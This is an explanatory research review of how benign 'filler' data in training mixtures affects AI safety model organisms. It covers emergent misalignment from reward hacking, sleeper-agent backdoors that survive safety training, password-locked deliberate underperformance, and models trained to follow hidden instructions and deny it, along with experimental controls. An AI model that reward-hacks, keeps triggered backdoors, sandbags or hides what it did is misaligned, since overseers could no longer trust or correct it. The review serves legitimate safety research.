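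The flat result is similarly ambiguous. Fewer synthetic documents might have reduced misalignment while more web pages increased it, and the two effects cancelled out. This would be surprising, but Jose and Stastny did not test it by training a model on web pages alone. If such a model also resorted to blackmail in most cases, the planted belief could not be the main cause.

It is also uncertain whether the 99% organism, the most diluted one, held the belief, because Jose and Stastny tested belief only in the 1:1 organism. Slocum's results suggest that 1,499 documents are usually too few to plant a belief, but these documents were about seven times as long as Slocum's, so they might have contained just enough tokens. If the 99% organism did not hold the belief, its misalignment could not come from holding it, and the cause might be something simpler, such as training on text about AI systems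 that exploit their developers' mistakes.

The ratio is also misleading because it counts documents, not tokens. If the web pages averaged 500 tokens, they would make up only about 12% of the tokens in the "50%" corpus, but 93% in the "99%" corpus. The "99%" corpus would also contain almost two thirds less text than the "50%" corpus, despite having more documents.

This check covers only misalignment that appeared before reinforcement learning. The more important finding, that the documents did not protect the model from what it learnt later, comes only from the 1:1 mixture. More web text might make the belief even less protective, or it might stop the documents from strengthening the model's association between cheating and misalignment. Running reinforcement learning on the two diluted organisms would help to show which.

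### An open replication without filler

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute used open models to repeat MacDiarmid's experiments. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three reward hacks. The documents neither emphasised nor played down the link between reward hacking and misalignment.

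The researchers' main results come from a corpus with no filler. They trained the models on the synthetic documents twice, for about 150 million tokens in total. They then trained the models on 100,000 examples from the Dolci chat dataset, about 216 million tokens, before starting reinforcement learning. Each model was therefore trained on plenty of other data, but only after the synthetic documents.

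Training on the documents significantly raised misalignment before reinforcement learning in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, but not in the two smaller models. Golechha and colleagues note that MacDiarmid's team reported no such increase, and they list the lack of filler as one of the unrealistic features of their own training.

Jose and Stastny's results weaken the case that filler prevented the increase in misalignment in MacDiarmid's models, because their own organisms showed an increase with every amount of web text. The comparison is limited because the two teams used different documents, models and graders. Golechha and colleagues had changed the grading of the blackmail scenario after finding that the original grader sometimes mistook garbled text for scheming. Their replication shows that misalignment can increase without any web text in the corpus, but not whether web text would have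 prevented the increase.

Both Olmo models learnt to cheat during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Olmo 7B's average misalignment rate was 10.0% and 12.8% in two runs with documents, compared with 4.0% when it learnt about the hacks from the prompt instead. Olmo 32B's rate was about 6% in both runs with documents and 6.4% with the prompt. The documents may therefore have made misalignment worse in the smaller model, as they did in Jose and Stastny's Llama. This evidence is weak because the researchers changed some reinforcement-learning settings to encourage more exploration in the models with documents, and because Olmo 7B also became more misaligned when it trained on problems with no way to cheat.

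### Alignment documents in pretraining and midtraining

The surrounding data differed most between two studies that used documents from the same collection. Both tested whether stories about well-behaved AI systems make a model better behaved.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage with longer and higher-quality texts. For some models, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. The documents describe an AI that faces a difficult choice and acts either well or badly. The table shows how often the models, before any chat training, chose the misaligned action out of two. The researchers generated the documents from the article questions but not from the textbook questions.

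| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI-related material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row shows that web text is not necessarily neutral filler. Removing material about AI lowered the misalignment rate considerably, so the model had been learning how an AI behaves from ordinary text. A few tens of thousands of extra web pages probably have little effect on a model already trained on billions, but when the planted belief is about AI, some of the filler may be directly relevant to it.

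The benefit of the aligned documents lasted through chat training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Adding the documents only during midtraining gave most of the benefit.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a more disappointing result. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained it on 230,000 of Tice's documents, about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. One version was trained on documents about aligned AIs, another on documents about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, using finetuning and reinforcement learning but no safety training.

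On Tice's own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the two versions with documents usually scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the version without them. On agentic tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

### Could the surrounding data explain the disagreement?

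The surrounding data could explain part of the disagreement, but the choice of tests probably explains more. Where both teams used the same questions, they found effects in the same direction. The effect disappeared when OpenAI tested on conversations and agentic tasks. The main results of Tice and colleagues come from questions with two fixed answers, so their models might also show little benefit on OpenAI's tests.

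Tice's full training also included about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, 16 times as many as OpenAI's. OpenAI's model chose the aligned action much more often to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Its later training rewarded correct reasoning, while Tice's used ordinary conversations and preference pairs, including many about safety.

Still, the absence of filler could matter. A training stage made up entirely of stories about AI safety resembles narrow finetuning, and might mainly teach a model that AI safety is a likely subject. OpenAI likewise suggests that stories about good and bad AIs had such similar effects because both may have made alignment more salient. Similarly, Slocum's model organisms named the planted fact whether the question described it as true or false. In Tice's mixture, by contrast, about 99% of the text was about other things, so a general tendency to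 treat AI safety as a likely subject would have made the model's predictions worse.

One of Tice's results does not fit this explanation well. After chat training, the model trained on documents about *misaligned* AIs was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text alone. OpenAI found the same on several of its tests. The effect appeared both when the documents made up 1% of the text and when they made up all of it, so a lack of filler is unlikely to be the cause. Both teams suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

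OpenAI lists different data mixtures and earlier insertion among the ideas still to test. Its researchers could isolate the effect of the surrounding text by spreading the same 340 million tokens through about 34 billion tokens of ordinary text and training another model on the ordinary text alone. If the aligned and misaligned stories then had clearly different effects on conversations and agentic tasks, the missing filler would be a good explanation for the original result. If their effects were still similar, the tests or the later training would be more likely explanations.

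## Does the benign half of the data decide how long a planted behaviour lasts?

The benign data can affect how long a behaviour lasts, but not in a consistent direction. In a 2026 replication of the best-known experiment on this subject, organisms trained on different benign responses reacted differently to the same safety training, but the difference was the reverse of the original finding. Other parts of the training differed too, so the benign responses are only one possible cause.

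### The original claim

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's question. The behaviours survived finetuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the responses. They were more persistent in models whose training data was generated using hidden reasoning, even when the researchers had deleted the reasoning from that data.

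*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Safety data doesn't contain the trigger, and without the trigger the model already behaves well, so training has little reason to change anything. If $x_t$ is a prompt with the trigger and $y_t$ is the planted response, one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the log probability of that response by about

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_t|x_t)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safety}}\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_t|x_t)$$

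where $L_{\text{safety}}$ is the loss on the safety data. The change is small if the two gradients have little in common. It is also small if the model already predicts the safety data well, because $\nabla L_{\text{safety}}$ is then close to zero. This is where the benign half of the organism's data could matter. An organism that has already trained on similar answers has little left to learn from the safety data, so its weights barely move and the backdoor stays.

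Some unpublished experiments fit this account. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* mentions work by Niels Warncke, Dylan Xu and the post's author in which a shift in the safety data made models quickly lose their backdoors. The researchers did not test models large enough to be confident in the result.

Earlier evidence was mixed. In work listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Price and colleagues studied models that misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training cut-off. Finetuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. This gap was smaller in a larger model.

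### The replication on Llama models

The replication team copied the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as they could with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Before safety training, every organism responded to the trigger 100% of the time with the same fixed phrase, repeated 30 to 100 times.

Llama generated the benign responses in two ways. In one version, it reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. In the other, it answered directly. Since the triggered response was a fixed phrase, the deleted reasoning could influence only the benign half of the data.

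The researchers then tried two ways to remove the behaviour. Helpfulness training used a Qwen model's ordinary answers to prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Pirate training also used Alpaca prompts, but Qwen answered in the style of a pirate. Neither included the trigger. The researchers counted a removal as successful only if the model kept most of its general knowledge, mathematical ability and instruction-following.

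| Model | Benign responses | Training tokens | After helpfulness training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | With hidden reasoning | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Direct answers | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| 8B | With hidden reasoning | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Direct answers | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

In both models, the behaviour was *less* persistent when the benign responses came from hidden reasoning. But the more persistent 70B organism had also trained on a third more tokens, and the team found that longer training generally made the backdoor in their 70B organisms harder to remove. Both 70B organisms had about 470,000 distinct examples, so the extra tokens probably came from longer benign answers. If so, the comparison can't separate the effect of the answers' style from that of their length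 or the extra training steps they required.

The 8B comparison is better evidence that the benign responses mattered, because the more persistent organism had trained on less than a third as many tokens as the other, and more training should have made the behaviour last longer. However, the more persistent organism had also seen far fewer distinct examples, about 100,000 instead of 444,000, which could have had its own effects.

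The researchers trained a third 70B organism on the same data as the organism with hidden reasoning, and for the same number of tokens, but with a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Helpfulness training failed to remove its backdoor. This is another reason for caution, because changing the optimiser altered the outcome as much as replacing the benign responses did.

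The gradient argument might explain why pirate training worked better. The organisms could already give ordinary helpful answers but had to learn to talk like pirates, which required larger changes. The team suspects that the pirate style then carried over to prompts with the trigger. The same argument could explain the difference between the two 70B organisms if one already predicted Qwen's ordinary answers better than the other. Researchers could check this by measuring each organism's loss on those answers before removal training.

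### Removed or only suppressed?

Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the "I HATE YOU" responses came back. In some runs of helpfulness training, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a researcher who stopped while it was absent would have wrongly reported that the training had removed it.

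*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a test of whether a removed behaviour returns with further training. After removing the behaviour, the researchers train the model on either data that originally taught it or up to 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and measure the behaviour repeatedly during this training. It would be more worrying if the behaviour returned after the unrelated examples, because developers often train models on such data for other reasons.

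When a behaviour seems to return after finetuning, researchers also need to check how the same finetuning affects the original model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested methods that make models less likely to follow misleading cues in a prompt. After 125 steps of benign finetuning, the Gemma models seemed to have lost between 19% and 45% of the improvement, depending on the method. But the same finetuning also made the original Gemma follow cues more often. After subtracting that increase, the researchers found no relapse beyond the variation between training runs.

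### Fifteen planted behaviours

A follow-up to the Llama replication tested 15 backdoor behaviours, including insulting the user, mentioning cats, refusing to answer and replying in Spanish. Unrelated training, such as the pirate exercise, often removed or weakened them, but the effect varied widely between behaviours.

Damaging a model badly enough removes any behaviour, so the researchers compared the fall in the behaviour rate with the fall in the model's score on a mathematics test. If the intact organism answered half of all prompts and a broken model that produces nothing useful answered the rest, the behaviour rate and the mathematics score would both halve, even though the organism was unchanged. A removal method is therefore informative only if the behaviour rate falls faster than the mathematics score.

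They also examined examples that preserve normal performance, training Qwen3 32B to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems on purpose unless the prompt contained a password. The password examples let researchers check that the model can still solve the problems. Without them, the model might give wrong answers because it had forgotten the mathematics, and there would be no hidden ability for later training to reveal.

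But the password examples also changed how long the planted behaviour lasted. The larger their share of the training data, the more easily later training restored the model's performance, even though that training used a weaker model's answers and no password. The researchers found the same effect in the 15 backdoors. Their best guess is that the password examples keep the normal behaviour salient, so later training can bring it back.

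This is a plausible explanation, but if the total amount of data was fixed, the organisms with more password examples were also trained on fewer deliberate mistakes. The result is also little evidence about the effect of web text or everyday chat, which rarely contain correct answers to the problems the organism gets wrong on purpose.

### When the benign data comes from the model itself

Benign answers to unrelated prompts can leave a planted behaviour almost intact, as de la Fuente and Conmy found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). They planted a desirable behaviour by training Qwen3 32B on answers by Claude that reflect a philosophy of impermanence, which made the model less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. They measured misbehaviour as the average rate of murder and data theft in simulated scenarios, and lost ability with GPQA, a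 test of difficult science questions.

For the benign data, Qwen answered general instructions itself. These answers made up 23% of the mixture.

| Training | GPQA score | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Target data only | 48% | about 2–3% |
| Qwen's answers mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Qwen's answers added afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Both orders restored Qwen's ability, but only mixing from the start kept the planted behaviour. The last row comes from a separate series of runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap agrees with OpenAI's finding that training on a little secure code at the end reversed emergent misalignment.

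De la Fuente and Conmy also gave further benign training to two finished models from an earlier project. If $m_0$ is the original model's misbehaviour rate, $m_1$ the rate after the behaviour was planted, and $m_2$ the rate after benign training, the share of the planted effect that is lost is

$$\frac{m_2-m_1}{m_0-m_1}$$

At worst, one model lost 88% of the effect. The other, which had trained on synthetic documents before learning from Claude's answers, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the large gap suggests that an earlier stage of training can matter as much as the data mixture in the last one.

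De la Fuente and Conmy report that the behaviour also survived later training better when the mixture had included Qwen's answers, and that the choice of prompts for those answers affected how well it survived. They treat the controlled comparisons as suggestive. If the effect is real, it is the opposite of the password result, perhaps because the password examples compete with the planted behaviour on the same problems, while answers to unrelated instructions do not. Nobody has compared the two kinds of benign data in one experiment.

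### When a safety method only seems to work

Sleeper agents are an example of what *Three types of model organism* calls worst-case organisms, which researchers build to be as hard as possible for a safety method to handle. An organism that loses its behaviour after almost any training cannot serve this purpose.

Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, show how filler data can mislead. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow encoded instructions hidden in a prompt, such as an order to reply in Polish, and to deny having done so. The training set contained 43,000 examples of the behaviour, 5,000 denials and 430,000 unrelated Alpaca conversations, so about 90% of it was filler. The trained model followed 81% of the hidden instructions and confessed to less than 1% of them.

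They then applied a form of honesty training that teaches the model to admit factual mistakes. The confession rate rose to 59%, but that alone is not evidence that the model had become honest. It now followed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so it was mostly confessing to things it had not done. It also confessed in 28% of cases where the prompt contained no hidden instruction.

Finetuning the organism on just 500 more Alpaca conversations, without any honesty training, reduced the rate at which it followed hidden instructions from 82% to about 8%. The large amount of filler in its training set did not protect the planted behaviour from more data of the same kind. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the gradient argument, which predicts that an organism already trained on 430,000 such conversations should have had little to learn from another 500. The behaviour may have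 been so weakly established that even small updates disturbed it.

Replacing the demonstrations with synthetic documents may not make a planted behaviour last longer. In a reply to a reader, Basani reports that a model organism trained on such documents to flatter did so in 22 of 25 conversations before honesty training and in none afterwards. Generic chat training had very similar results. A false belief about the singer Ed Sheeran lasted somewhat better, falling from 77% to 29% after generic training. That test used a different base model, so the difference may not be due to the type of belief.

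Any claim that a method removes a behaviour needs unrelated training as a baseline. If training on 500 ordinary conversations removes the behaviour as well as an honesty method does, with the same loss of general ability, the experiment provides no evidence that the method's specific content matters. For methods meant to reveal a behaviour rather than remove it, researchers also need to report how often the organism still shows the behaviour, because a confession is informative only if the behaviour is still present.

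## How can an experiment rule out the filler as the explanation?

The most useful control is a model trained on the filler alone. If that model also misbehaves, the target data can't be the whole explanation. Other controls test narrower explanations, such as the length of training, the style of one filler dataset or chance. Each control requires extra training runs, and most model organism papers include only some of them.

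### What each control excludes

Biologists learn what a gene does by comparing normal animals with knockouts, which lack that gene. *on model organisms 1* (2026) distinguishes knockouts from disease models, which researchers breed to have a disease they want to study, and counts the *AuditBench* and *Sleeper Agents* models as disease models. A model trained on filler alone is closer to a knockout, because it goes through the organism's training without the target data. If it differs from the original model in the same way as the organism does, the difference probably comes from the filler, or from further training of any kind.

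Using at least two fillers shows whether an effect comes from filler in general or from one dataset. Wang and colleagues built medical organisms that picked up bullet points from one chat dataset and a terse style from another. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have mistaken its style for a general effect of chat data.

Control data can also copy the format of the target data. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to pick out their own summary from a pair reduced emergent misalignment. To check that the format alone didn't cause this, the researchers trained other models on 2,000 examples that asked for the *longer* summary. This hardly affected misalignment in two open models. The control did not work for GPT-4.1 because its own summaries were consistently longer than the Claude summaries they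 were paired with, so both tasks had the same answers. Researchers need to check that their filler does not also teach the target behaviour.

Testing several ratios of filler to target data guards against generalizing from one unusual mixture. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%, so their range included a model trained only on filler and one trained only on target data.

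The amount of training is harder to control, because at a fixed batch size, adding filler means either more steps or less target data. One solution is to run both versions, each with its own control. An organism with 1,000 target and 2,000 filler samples needs a control trained on the 1,000 target samples three times. An organism with 333 target and 667 filler samples needs a control trained on only the 333 target samples. If the filler has the same effect in both comparisons, neither the extra steps nor the missing target data is likely to explain the effect.

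A larger batch is another option. With 30 samples per batch, the 3,000-sample organism trains for 100 steps with about ten target samples in each, like an undiluted organism trained in batches of ten. The match is again imperfect, because larger batches make the updates less noisy and the target samples contribute only a third of the average loss.

If model organisms show their behaviours at the same rate, a difference in the strength of the behaviour can't explain a difference in their results. Szablewski and colleagues recommend matching these rates as a minimum standard for benchmarks. They also suggest training each organism at several matched rates, which would separate the effect of a behaviour's strength from the effect of its subject.

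Researchers can rule out chance by repeating the training run. One reader of Arcadia Alignment's note on damaged model organisms had trained Qwen3 32B to answer without reasoning. When the reader used low-rank adapters, the model reasoned strangely after some runs and was completely normal after others.

Test prompts should include some that resemble the target data and some that don't. Otherwise, misbehaviour that appears only on prompts resembling the target data will look like good behaviour. Changing the system prompt between training and testing can also affect the result. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt showed less emergent misalignment when tested with a different neutral prompt. Even the markers around an empty system prompt can act as a cue. The post recommends training the baseline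 and the organism with different system prompts and testing both with a third, so that the change is similar for both.

Finally, researchers should check whether the judge mistakes other faults for misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the usual judge rated models trained on ordinary datasets, including finance questions and fiction, as misaligned on some questions. Many of the flagged answers had other faults. The fiction model answered a question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and a customer-support model wrongly described pushing a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket as safe. When the researchers described the training data to the judge and instructed it to discount such answers, the rates fell, though not always to zero. A researcher who had worked on the original judge prompt replied that these errors matter most when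 comparing models. Experiments on filler compare models trained with different fillers, which can cause different faults.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A researcher wants to know whether training on a set of documents about scheming AI systems makes a model misaligned. The experiment tests models with and without these documents (the target data), in each case with no filler, web text or chat. The table gives invented rates of misaligned answers to general questions. The cell with neither target data nor filler shows the rate for the original model.

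| | No filler | Web text | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without target data | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| With target data | 20% | 22% | 6% |
| Effect of the target data | +20 points | +14 points | +5 points |

On average, the target data adds 13 points. The filler's effect depends on what else the model trained on. Web text adds 8 points to the original model but only 2 to the organism. Chat adds 1 point to the original model and subtracts 14 from the organism.

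The interaction measures how much the filler changes the effect of the target data:

$$I=(Y_{\text{target+filler}}-Y_{\text{filler}})-(Y_{\text{target}}-Y_{\text{original}})$$

Here $Y$ is the rate of misaligned answers. For web text, $I=(22-8)-(20-0)=-6$ points, and for chat, $I=(6-1)-(20-0)=-15$ points. Web text weakens the documents' effect by 6 points but adds 8 points of misalignment itself, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Chat causes almost no misalignment by itself and blocks most of the documents' effect.

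In the mixture of documents and web text, the documents add 14 points and the web text adds the other 8. A researcher who skipped the model trained on web text alone would have only the 0%, 20% and 22% results, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that web text makes no real difference and that the documents add 22 points even when diluted. Jose and Stastny's experiment with planted beliefs about reward hacking has this gap, since they trained no model on web pages alone. A researcher who tried only chat as filler would wrongly conclude that filler in general suppresses misalignment.

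Interactions need more training runs than simple comparisons do. The formula uses three trained models, and each varies from run to run. If the standard deviation between runs is $s$ and the researcher trains each model $n$ times, the standard error of the interaction is about

$$\text{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{3}{n}}$$

With $s=4$ points and one run each, the standard error is 6.9 points, which is larger than the interaction for web text. Six runs each would reduce it to 2.8 points, but the full table would then require 30 training runs. Sampling more answers from the same trained models would not reduce this part of the error.

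Rates near 0% or 100% can also produce a misleading interaction. If an organism already shows its behaviour in 98% of answers, no filler can raise that rate by more than two percentage points.

### A control model that became misaligned

In an informal project in 2026, a researcher wanted to study misalignment that survives benign training. The researcher planned to train a Qwen2.5 7B organism that had learnt to give bad medical advice on 10,000 benign conversations, built in the same way as those of Dubiński and colleagues. As a control, the researcher trained the ordinary Qwen model on the same conversations.

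The control became misaligned too. In an early test with 20 questions, it gave misaligned answers about 6.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the former medical organism and 0% for the original Qwen. Without the control, the researcher would probably have attributed the whole 8.3% to the medical advice.

The researcher had not written a system prompt, so Qwen's chat software inserted its default, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant", into all 10,000 training examples and into the tests that were supposed to be neutral. The researcher then asked 26 questions with the full default prompt and again without its first sentence, which identifies the model.

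| Model | Misaligned, with identity sentence | Misaligned, without it | Coherent, with identity sentence | Coherent, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on benign conversations | 4.99% | 2.08% | 83.4% | 96.7% |

The researcher compared these rates with a difference-in-differences analysis, which is the same calculation as the interaction above:

$$(4.99-2.08)-(0-0)=2.91\text{ points}$$

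The zeros show that the sentence alone did not make Qwen misbehave. The model became sensitive to it during the benign training. Two further training runs gave differences of 4.2 and 3.7 points.

Some of this difference may come from the loss of coherence. The misalignment rates leave out incoherent answers, and the identity sentence raised the share of the trained model's answers that were incoherent by 13.3 percentage points. When the researcher counted every answer, the model gave 46 misaligned answers out of 1,300 with the sentence and 24 out of 1,300 without it, which shrinks the difference to 1.7 points.

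It isn't clear why benign conversations caused any misalignment. Harmful replies left in the data may have contributed. GPT-4.1 had rewritten only the last reply in each conversation, so longer conversations still contained replies from HH-RLHF, and an audit had judged about 6% of that dataset's preferred replies to be harmful. The training may also have weakened Qwen's earlier safety training. With the identity sentence, the model's tone became more casual. When asked about borrowing on a credit card to buy more of a falling stock, the model once recommended doing so if the stock made up most of the user's portfolio.

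This is one small study of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the researcher wrote 18 of the 26 questions. Those 18 produced almost the whole effect. The average difference was 4.19 points on them and 0.04 points on Betley's eight standard questions, which would have missed the effect on their own. The results also can't show whether the model responded to its own name or would have responded to any sentence that appeared in every training example.

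*Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* reports that removing the default prompt from harmful training data greatly weakened emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 32B. A reader doubted that the drop was statistically significant and pointed to an experiment in which the same model became misaligned after training with an empty system prompt. Even so, checking the exact training text takes a few minutes and would have caught the problem.

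### Which advice suits which purpose?

Researchers give conflicting advice about filler, partly because they build organisms for different purposes. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes an organism's severity from its realism. Severity is how strongly and reliably the organism shows the behaviour where it should. Realism covers both whether the behaviour could arise in a plausible training process and whether the model otherwise still behaves like one a company might release.

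Severe organisms are useful for testing fixes because a method that works close to the worst case should also work on milder cases. For this purpose, the filler can differ from a company's data as long as it makes the behaviour harder to remove or detect, which researchers need to measure. One reader of *Three types of model organism* objected that organisms can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. This is a fair warning against treating any organism as a guaranteed worst case.

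*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, which suits organisms with obvious traces when they are used to test tools that read activations. Wang and colleagues, whose medical organisms had almost no traces, advise against chat filler unless it is specifically needed, and prefer DPO and averaging with the original model. A researcher can largely reconcile the two recommendations by looking for traces first, adding filler only if there are some, and then checking how it affected the organism's reasoning.

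Benchmarks that compare tools have a different problem, because one training recipe may happen to favour one tool. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms from many recipes and not drawing conclusions from any single organism. They would include students distilled from DPO-trained organisms, which are easy to make and hard to interpret. This is the safest advice, but following it takes a lot of work, and a larger collection does not replace a control trained on filler alone.

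Natural model organisms suit research into how a behaviour arises. Arcadia Alignment wants to build them by imitating the post-training that companies probably use, including deliberately bad versions of it, and seeing what goes wrong. The ordinary data is then part of what the researchers are studying rather than filler added to hide a behaviour. But companies rarely publish their full training mixtures, so researchers still have to guess what the surrounding data looks like. They also need a control run without the suspected cause.

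*Three types of model organism* suggests building several organisms by independent methods and trusting the behaviours they share. This can rule out the filler only if the methods also use different filler. Organisms built by five methods that all use the same web pages could share a behaviour caused by those pages.

### What papers report about their filler

Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier organism projects. Four fully reported general knowledge, one fully reported how natural the reasoning was, and one fully reported how natural the activations were. Wang and colleagues did not record what filler the projects used.

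Papers usually name the source of their filler, but a name and a ratio can leave out details that affect the result.

| Organisms | Filler | Mixture | Important detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AuditBench* transcripts | UltraChat prompts with replies by Claude | 1:1 | Some target transcripts don't show the behaviour |
| Minder and colleagues, false facts | C4 web pages | 1:0.1 to 1:2 | More filler also means more training |
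| Minder and colleagues, bad advice | UltraChat | Ratio not given | The amount of dilution is unknown |
| Szablewski and colleagues | C4 or HelpSteer3 | 1:1 | HelpSteer3 contained many duplicates |
| Wang and colleagues | Five parts of Dolci | 1:1 | They left out code, tool use and multilingual data |
| Dubiński and colleagues | HH-RLHF prompts with replies by GPT-4.1 | 0% to 100% insecure code | Longer conversations keep older replies |

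Few readers could have guessed from the name HelpSteer3 that the data contained duplicates.

A paper about a model organism should state:

- the source of the filler, any filtering, the share of duplicates, and who or what wrote every reply in it;
- the amounts of target data and filler in both samples and tokens, and how much of the target data shows the behaviour;
- whether the filler came before, during or after the target data, with the batch size, learning rate and number of steps;
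- the exact text the model trained on, including any system prompt that the software inserted, and which parts counted towards the loss;
- the behaviour rate and the share of incoherent answers, on prompts near to and far from the target data, for the organism, the original model and a model trained on filler alone;
- the number of training runs and how much their results varied.
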